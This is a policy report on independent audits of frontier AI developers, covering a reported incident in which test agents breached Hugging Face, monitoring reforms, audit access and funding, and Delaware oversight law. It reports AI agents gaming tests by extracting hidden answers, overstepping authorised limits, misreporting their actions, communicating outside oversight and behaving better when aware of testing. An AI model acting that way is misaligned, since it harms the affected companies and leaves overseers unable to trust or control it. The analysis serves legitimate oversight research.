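They also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, because there was so much material. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

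None of the seven questions OpenAI agreed to was about what the company should do next. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for investigations in general, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. So, unlike in the gpt-oss case, there is no list of recommendations to check against OpenAI's later conduct. The investigators could influence OpenAI mainly by changing its view of what had happened.

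### What OpenAI knew and what it changed

Some OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to agents in the same kind of hacking test but advised that the run did not need to stop. After a worse failure on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders who dealt with that failure had not realized that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

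Whether the danger was new to the company therefore depends on which people in the company are meant. If an auditor had taken the May observation straight to the board, the board might have learned something new. But the June alarm reached people whose job was to respond, and they let the run continue.

OpenAI changed a great deal after the attack, and the order of events shows how many causes were at work:

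| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee |
| 29–31 July | METR and Redwood make their first visit |
| 5–6 August | Second visit |
| 7 August | OpenAI says its coming Astra model may have critical hacking abilities, and pauses work that falls short of stricter security rules |
| 15–16 August | Third visit |
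| 18 August | OpenAI announces changes to its safety practices |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |

OpenAI (2026) promised the review on 21 July, eight days before the outsiders arrived. OpenAI later confirmed that it had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident. It kept larger runs on hold for longer. It has since moved risky work into more isolated systems and restricted internet access. Monitors must now read the reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all tool-use tests involving a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

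Most of this would surely have happened without METR and Redwood. OpenAI didn't need an auditor to learn that its isolation had failed, because its software had just broken into another company's servers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) traces the August restrictions to OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, and OpenAI gives the attack and Astra's abilities as separate reasons for its new safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same two reasons.

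There is better evidence that the security firm CrowdStrike shaped the technical repairs than that METR and Redwood did. OpenAI credits its external advisers, including CrowdStrike, with checking key findings and helping to identify changes to technology and procedures. It says only that METR and Redwood's work "informed its own analysis". Many of the methods for improving models' behavior were in development well before the attack.

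Officials and the press also applied pressure. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the reports came out. These demands were for disclosure, so they more plausibly explain the length of OpenAI's report than the design of its new sandboxes, the isolated computers on which agents run.

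The outside report may still have influenced OpenAI's changes. It appeared eight days after OpenAI announced them, but OpenAI had received at least two private versions before the announcement.

That influence may show in the published explanations of the agents' motives, which differ in emphasis. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI wrote that looking up solutions online was a main reason, though it also described agents that already had an answer but kept attacking because they feared it would not count.

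The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have an answer and are trying to get it accepted. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. This fits the investigators' account, but it fits OpenAI's own analysis equally well, which found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Without the private reports and OpenAI's earlier drafts, an outsider can't tell whether the investigators persuaded OpenAI or OpenAI persuaded them.

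An unplanned test of the new controls came on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August the company had said that staff should pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring worked as OpenAI had promised, but the response was slower than that rule would allow. This alert may have belonged to a lower category.

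### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models but cannot block them. Since May 2025 it has tried to defeat the safeguards on OpenAI's products, including GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its users. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes the work as continuous rather than tied to a single launch, with quick exchanges between the testers and OpenAI's engineers.

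These conditions suit small repairs, because an engineer who hears about a weakness can fix it within a week without anyone having to reconsider the launch. But the description does not show that the institute's findings led OpenAI to fix any particular weakness before release. Showing that would require a public record of what the institute reported, when it reported it, and what OpenAI changed.

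The institute's finding about GPT-6 Astra is clearer. In simulations, the model was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Mint's report of the result includes no reply from OpenAI. OpenAI says in its safety overview for the model that it strengthened protections against harmful hacking, whether a user requests it or the model does it unprompted, and that outsiders helped test how well the model resists users who try to get round its safeguards. These measures address the same kind of danger, but OpenAI may have planned them before it heard from the institute.

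The institute names models, which METR's joint assessment of the four companies does not. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models are named, anyone can now ask Anthropic what it did about Mythos 5's actions.

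### A release that insiders stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with no known referral from outside the company. The model was due in October, and OpenAI expected to build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised without checking first, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

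The decision was expensive, coming to light a day before OpenAI's developer conference, the obvious place to promote a new model. Customers would also have noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Jain presented this as a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. OpenAI had seen the danger of persistence in July, when agents that spent longer on a task were more likely to end up on the message board.

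People who think the company should keep the decision can fairly cite this OpenAI case. Staff found a fault, someone with the authority to act learned of it, and the company gave up a launch date. The case is better evidence than Meta's delay of its Muse agent because OpenAI described the fault as well as the delay.

But the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had just halted training and tool use on its most capable models after the incident of 20 September, and its chief executive had joined calls for slower development. Another accident would have been very damaging. When employees told executives about poor monitoring earlier in the year, the executives responded by talking about release schedules. OpenAI seems to have become much more willing to act on bad news from its own staff between those warnings and September, so one decision made soon after a scandal is a poor guide to what it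 would do in a quiet year.

The case also makes outside influence harder to prove. If OpenAI sometimes shelves a model on its own initiative, a launch it cancels after an audit may be one it would have cancelled anyway.

### A record that would settle the question

An outsider would have to know what the company believed and planned before it read the finding to measure the effect of a referral. The company could list the faults it knows about, the repairs it intends to make and the planned launch date in a dated note, and leave the note with someone it does not control. Such a note would have shown how much of Apollo's warning Anthropic had anticipated, and which of OpenAI's August changes were already under way on 29 July.

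The record would need the date and text of the finding, the company's decision and reasons, the name of the person who decided, and the resulting delay and expense. Someone would have to check later whether the company had made the promised change and whether it worked. The record should include audits the company ended early and findings it kept confidential, since leaving them out would make referral look more successful than it is.

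It would also need a comparison with serious faults that the company's own staff found. Suppose companies delay 10% of launches when their staff find such a fault. Outsiders refer similar faults before ten other launches, and the companies delay three. If referral made no difference, three or more delays would still happen about 7% of the time, so the result would be suggestive at best. Four or more would happen only about 1% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the ten decisions are independent, which is doubtful when a handful of companies make all of them.

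Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 would barely qualify for such a count, because it concerned an unfinished version. The most useful cases would be ones where a company knew about a fault and had decided to launch anyway, and an outsider then reported the same fault. If the company then moved the launch date, the referral would be the most likely reason.

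## How access, scope, pay and publication rights shape a finding

A complete record of what companies did with findings would still omit the findings that auditors never made. Before any decision-maker reads a report, the company has usually chosen the auditor and decided what the auditor can see, which questions are in scope, how long the work lasts and what the auditor may publish. Any of these choices can narrow a finding without anyone rejecting it. Companies have legitimate reasons for controlling an audit, such as protecting trade secrets, keeping out attackers and correcting mistakes, but those reasons justify some controls much better than others.

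### What the auditor can see

Most outside evaluators have "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model text and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or retrain it on their own data. With "white-box" access, they can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

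The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it in detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels and matched each to a standard named in the Code:

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
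| Model | Black-box, including versions without safety training or filters | Adds retraining, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of the training data, performance of safeguards, assertions about the company's own tests | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of the company's test methods | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports |
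| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Might suit | A minor update or low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A launch that depends on the result |

At Level 1, evaluators will probably find only obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Level 2 today. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They acknowledge that the match with the Code is an interpretation others may not share. Companies have sometimes fallen short even of Level 1. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

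Deeper access has become more important because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers edited the model's written reasoning to remove remarks about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with black-box access could not have run this experiment, because they can't edit the model's reasoning.

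Reading a model's reasoning also isn't enough to detect test awareness. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model stated such awareness at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo wants outsiders to be able to examine activations, retrain the model and use any tool the company uses to make a model less aware of being tested.

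Apollo's argument is sound, although Apollo would benefit from better access. Tests are better at proving a fault than at ruling one out, and a clean result is even weaker evidence when the model may be behaving well only because it is being tested. Restricted access therefore most weakens reassuring conclusions, the ones a company is most likely to advertise.

Apollo also proposes parity, under which outside evaluators get the same access as the company's own evaluators unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works equally well. This would avoid much of the argument about what "appropriate" means, and the company would already have built the tools. But if the company's own evaluators lack the access they need to test its models well, parity would leave outside evaluators with the same limitation.

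Developers have real security reasons to restrict access. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, that a model without safety training could help a dishonest evaluator attack computer systems, and that someone who reviews several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

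A company can let evaluators work with a model's internals without handing over the model. Evaluators can send commands to the company's servers, or work in its offices on temporary accounts that record what they do. Security is therefore a good reason to control how outsiders examine a model, but a much weaker reason to prevent them from doing so. Anthropic already takes this approach with METR's staff, who use company laptops.

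### How much an audit can establish

Access to one model reveals little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade each audit as a whole, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs they give are their own loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks and reads some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–600,000 |
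| AAL-2 | Spends months on systems and company practices, samples logs, interviews staff | Negligence; test results that the company picked because they looked good | Faults outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitors for years and may examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
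| AAL-4 | Adds hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

In the earlier invented example, a company's old job queue hid one agent in eight from its monitor. An AAL-1 auditor would read that the monitor covered every agent and would mostly have to believe it. An AAL-2 auditor would find the gap if its sample happened to include the old queue or if an engineer mentioned it in an interview. An AAL-3 auditor would have its own account of the company's computing power and could notice that some of it was running agents that did not appear in any log. AAL-4 is meant for a company that had hidden the queue deliberately.

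An AAL-1 auditor can say that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but not that the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error", and describe several ways to make it. An auditor may examine the flagship product while an internal tool has much broader permissions. The company may change a filter after the audit. Or the public product may be secure while the servers that store the model are not. In each case, readers may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate finding.

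A company can exploit this without lying by agreeing to an AAL-1 audit and announcing that independent experts have examined its safety. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level and what it left out. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company and not just leaving a gap in the report. Financial auditing standards already provide for this.

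Money isn't a good reason to stay at AAL-1. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, a $1 million audit at AAL-2 would be about 0.1% of that budget. Staff time and launch delays probably cost it more. But money alone can't get a company to the top level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year, that AAL-3 was very difficult and that AAL-4 was infeasible without new technology.

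### Who sets the questions, and how long they get

An auditor with excellent access can still examine the wrong question. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should choose their own measures and be able to widen the scope as they learn more, because a narrow scope lets a company technically keep a promise while leaving the main risk unexamined. By contrast, OpenAI limited METR's gpt-oss recommendations to further testing that it could finish within 14 business days.

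Time limits have a similar effect. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build software to get the best performance from a particular model, or repeat tests that went wrong. They have to use their existing tests, which were designed for earlier models.

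METR had a short schedule for evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after learning of the possible bug and ten days after first receiving the model, which is less than half of the Code's 20 business days.

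METR redid the work, and its published results date from after the warning unless it says otherwise. But it read the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts, and it couldn't compare its own agent software with OpenAI's on exactly the same tasks. It concluded that the model posed a low risk of taking over AI research or surviving on its own outside human control. It did not assess the model's alignment, its use by criminals, its knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to persuade people.

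METR chose some of these gaps itself. It had considered whether GPT-5 might sabotage OpenAI's own research, but it left that question out for the later model because a convincing answer might need much closer collaboration with the developer. An evaluator that expects limited access may leave out harder questions before the company has to refuse anything. Readers who look only for refusals will miss these omissions.

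When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed better and longer tasks at least as much as it needed more days. It tried to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours, with enormous uncertainty, if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

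The developers' main reason for short evaluations is the launch date. Their staff must also supervise the evaluators, and a model can change so much in the last 20 business days before launch that evaluators study a version nobody will use. This last point is fair, but it is a reason to start earlier and let evaluators follow the model through training, as embedded evaluators can, rather than give them a single week at the end.

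Companies also have a good reason to agree a scope in advance, since they can't prepare data and staff for an unlimited inquiry. They have much less reason to forbid the auditor from widening the scope when evidence turns up, or from telling readers what it asked for and didn't get. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. A company could therefore share many files and still keep an audit shallow by restricting whom the auditor may talk to.

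### Facts the company confirms in writing

Evaluators have no practical way to check some facts that can change what a test result means. For instance, if a developer had trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, the absence of such thoughts would prove very little. METR addresses this with an assurance checklist of statements about the model and its training, which the company confirms in writing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers for GPT-5 made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

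For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's assurances included the following, in METR's summary:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
- No direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

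METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. So the checklist can't protect anyone from a company that lies, and it gives limited protection from one that is mistaken. Brundage and colleagues associate this heavy reliance on company statements with AAL-1.

The checklist is still useful because it gets the company to state what the evaluator would otherwise have assumed. The company may also check its facts before it answers, or after a follow-up question, as Anthropic did when METR asked about training pressure on its models' reasoning. METR has kept developing the method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to a questionnaire METR wrote for its 2026 assessment of four companies.

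Protecting trade secrets may justify keeping details private, such as the amount of computing power behind a model, but not refusing to say whether the company suppressed a model's abilities, because a yes or no would help a competitor very little.

### What the auditor may publish

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023 and later said that nobody should consider this work an audit. METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to report its findings outside the companies, and had no formal agreement that the findings would inform a launch. It could not retrain GPT-4 and never tested the version that OpenAI released.

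Access has improved much since then. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a version without its guardrails, the raw reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI. METR's right to publish has changed less. The evaluation again took place under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public post. The same terms applied to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI also reviewed the GPT-5 report.

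METR describes the approval as a check for confidential material, and had an informal understanding with OpenAI to that effect. It says it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR removed from the GPT-5 report: details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI had received on 1 August 2025. He too said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions.

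These cuts are modest. The loss of the checklist wording matters most, because readers who see only METR's summary can't tell how carefully OpenAI hedged its answers. METR acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should therefore not treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

A company can benefit from blocking reports without readers' knowledge. Suppose that outsiders carry out 100 evaluations and 20 of them find a serious fault. If companies block half of the bad reports, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10 describe a serious fault. The apparent rate of serious faults falls from one in five to one in nine, even though every published report is accurate. If evaluators could at least announce that a company had blocked a report, readers would know that ten were missing. Nothing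 suggests that OpenAI blocked a report by METR, but readers can't rule that out when the agreement allows blocking.

Correcting errors, removing secrets and fixing security holes are good reasons for a company to read a draft first. They justify a right to comment, a short delay and redactions on listed grounds, but not a veto over the conclusions. Lawyers and security engineers are better placed than a communications team to catch leaked technical details, so it is hard to see why the communications team should have to approve a report for that purpose. For accuracy, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor record the company's objections and, where appropriate, publish them with the auditor's replies.

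Chiodo went further, telling Krywko that a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, because an auditor who published instructions for exploiting an unfixed fault would make people less safe. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, makes the better criticism that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The company decides what counts as a secret, and is most tempted to define the term broadly when the evidence is embarrassing.

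Redaction is hardest to handle when the confidential material is also evidence for the finding. The details that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its AI research might have helped competitors, but without them the public has to trust METR's judgement of material that few others can see. An evaluator can reduce this problem by saying whether the redacted material was important to its conclusions. At the start of its 2026 report on four companies, METR stated that nothing it had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement reveals no secrets, so the company has no reason to object to it on grounds of confidentiality.

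METR also has its own rules to protect companies' information. It sorts what it knows into six confidentiality levels, and only the researchers directly involved learn which developer's unreleased model they are testing. Such rules give a company less reason to insist on approving every sentence an evaluator publishes. Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded staff suggest that it accepts this, although it still held a veto over another METR review in October.

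### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who is free to publish may still hesitate to criticise the company that pays its fee. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013).

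Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

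- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant could not reward or punish them.
- Independent staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these repeat measurements, called back-checks, showed that they had reported accurately.

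Under the old system, in which plants paid their auditors, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so it's unlikely that the old system simply employed worse auditors.

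Emissions from the plants under the new system also fell modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure. Much of the drop came from the plants that had polluted most.

Supporters of independent auditors often cite the experiment, and it is strong evidence about honest reporting. But the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. An AI developer that moved its auditor's fee into a central fund, but still chose the auditor and allowed no back-checks, might get much less than the 80% improvement. The experiment is also very weak evidence about referral alone. The reports went to a regulator that could close a plant, so the fall in pollution doesn't show that companies act on honest findings when nobody can punish them.

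The result about honesty may not fully apply to AI audits. A plant owner in Gujarat wanted a false report because the regulator would read it. A company that receives a private audit has less reason to buy a flattering one, since it would deceive only itself. The company has more reason to want one if someone else will read the report. Under the White House Accord, for example, executives may hire the auditor who reports on their work to a committee of the board, which would put them in much the same position as the plant owners. Back-checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second person could measure the same chimney, because experts may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive.

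AI auditors are funded in different ways. METR relies mostly on donations, from donors including the Audacious Project, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

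METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It was once less strict. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Other evaluators depend more on developers. Apollo Research began in 2023 with philanthropic grants, but companies also hire it, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, while Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Commercial firms such as Schellman sell their services to the companies they assess, as most financial auditors do.

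Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that earned all its income in equal shares from five frontier developers would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, and that auditors could also take clients outside the frontier. Because many of the experts own shares in AI companies, they would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

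An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money can still depend on them. METR uses significant amounts of free computing from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Other donors could presumably pay for that computing, but only the developer can grant access to its unreleased models, and it can withdraw that access after a harsh report. Even a well-funded evaluator therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, as METR has acknowledged.

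Embedding evaluators in the company may add social pressure. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither offered evidence from AI companies, where embedded evaluators had barely started work. Because an outsider who never meets the staff will miss a lot, rotating evaluators is a better response to the risk than keeping them out of the company.

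Companies want to choose their evaluators because few people are competent to examine a frontier model, and because they must trust whoever sees their secrets. These are good reasons to let a company reject an evaluator with poor security or close ties to a competitor, but not to let it pick its favorite qualified evaluator or drop one after an unwelcome finding.

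## Whether the law makes a company answer a finding

A company that is free to ignore an auditor might still be held liable in court for doing so. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials Trump formed after signing the White House Accord, relied partly on this idea in a CNBC interview on 12 October 2026. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested auditors could report to company boards while the government verifies compliance and pursues enforcement. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Kupor has a law degree and was formerly a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

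In its strongest form, the argument is that the Accord needs no penalties of its own, because directors who ignore an outside auditor breach their duty to the company and may have to pay for the damage personally.

Directors do have such a duty, but courts in Delaware, where most of the Accord's signatories are incorporated, hold them liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. In Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, lawyers at Akerman note that no final Delaware decision has yet applied the duty to a failure of AI governance. The best guide is therefore a line of cases about other industries.

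### How Delaware courts judge oversight

The line of cases begins with *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. Shareholders said the directors should have noticed. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about the company's compliance with the law. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. An outside accounting firm had reported no material weaknesses in the company's controls, which helped the directors.

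In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court turned Allen's reasoning into a test. Directors are liable if they completely failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known they were not doing their job. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. The directors won, partly because the consultancy KPMG had described a reasonable compliance system in a report that regulators had made the bank commission.

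For two decades after *Caremark*, these suits rarely survived a motion to dismiss, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they could. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

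Two years later, a Delaware judge let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the judge found it plausible that the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem rather than a warning. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

Courts decided *Marchand* and *Boeing* at an early stage, assuming the shareholders' allegations were true, and both cases later settled. They show that directors can face a serious lawsuit over safety, but leave open whether a court would make a director pay after a trial.

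### What a written finding can prove

Bad faith depends on what directors knew, which is hard for outsiders to prove. A written finding makes that easier because it is dated, describes the fault and may show who received it. If the minutes of the next four board meetings never mention the finding, a shareholder has good evidence that the board knew of the fault and did nothing.

Shareholders can often get such documents before they sue, because Delaware lets them inspect a company's records for a proper purpose. In 2025 the state narrowed this right mainly to formal records, such as minutes and the material that a board or committee received in connection with its actions. An audit report that a committee discussed and acted on should qualify. A report that the committee received but did not act on might not, though it is the one a shareholder would most want to see.

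Who receives the finding also matters. An email to executives, like the one in which two OpenAI employees complained about poor monitoring, proves little about what the board knew. Executives have an oversight duty too, as a Delaware judge held in a 2023 case about McDonald's, but it generally covers only their own part of the business. The Accord sends audit reports to a board committee, which makes it much harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

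Directors who have reasons for refusing to act on a finding are usually safe from liability. Suppose the committee in the invented example questions the engineers about the unmonitored agents, learns that these agents cannot reach the internet, and decides to leave the old job queue alone until spring. If an accident follows, the decision may look foolish, but Delaware courts are very reluctant to second-guess directors who considered a finding and made a judgement. In the McDonald's case, the judge dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings, even though the shareholders thought the response was inadequate.

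Courts are equally lenient when directors respond badly. After Russian hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to break into its customers' systems, shareholders sued, complaining that the board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. A judge dismissed the case in 2022. He thought the responsible committee had done a poor job, but that this was not enough to show bad faith, and that the directors had not let the company break any law.

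Delaware judges distinguish between a company that breaks the law and one that takes a business risk that turns out badly, and they have been unwilling to apply the oversight duty to the second. This limit matters most for AI because many findings about frontier models are about risk. A report that a model may be able to deceive its users describes a danger, but not necessarily an offence. *Marchand* and *Boeing* both concerned heavily regulated products, where a safety failure was often also a breach of the law.

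A statute can give a finding much more force in corporate law, even if it never mentions directors. Once New York's RAISE Act applies, for example, an auditor who reports that a large developer has departed from its own safety framework is also reporting a likely breach of the law. Delaware law lets a board decide that a risk is worth taking, but it does not let the board knowingly break the law for profit.

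### Who could sue the signatories

The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. The shareholder must usually show that at least half of the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue, for example because they face a serious risk of liability themselves. People harmed by a model can't bring such a case unless they own shares. They would have to sue the company for negligence or over a defective product, and a written warning could help show that the company should have foreseen the harm.

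| Signatory | Where incorporated | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation | No |
| Google | Delaware, through its parent Alphabet | Yes |
| Meta | Delaware | Yes |
| Nvidia | Delaware | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |

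The entries for Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia follow the annual reports they filed in 2025. A stock market listing creates many more possible plaintiffs. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares, and anyone who holds one can in principle bring an oversight claim about conduct after they bought it. Seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Outside shareholders can't outvote them but can sue without winning a vote. On Anthropic's board of seven, they would need to show that at least four directors could not judge the claim fairly.

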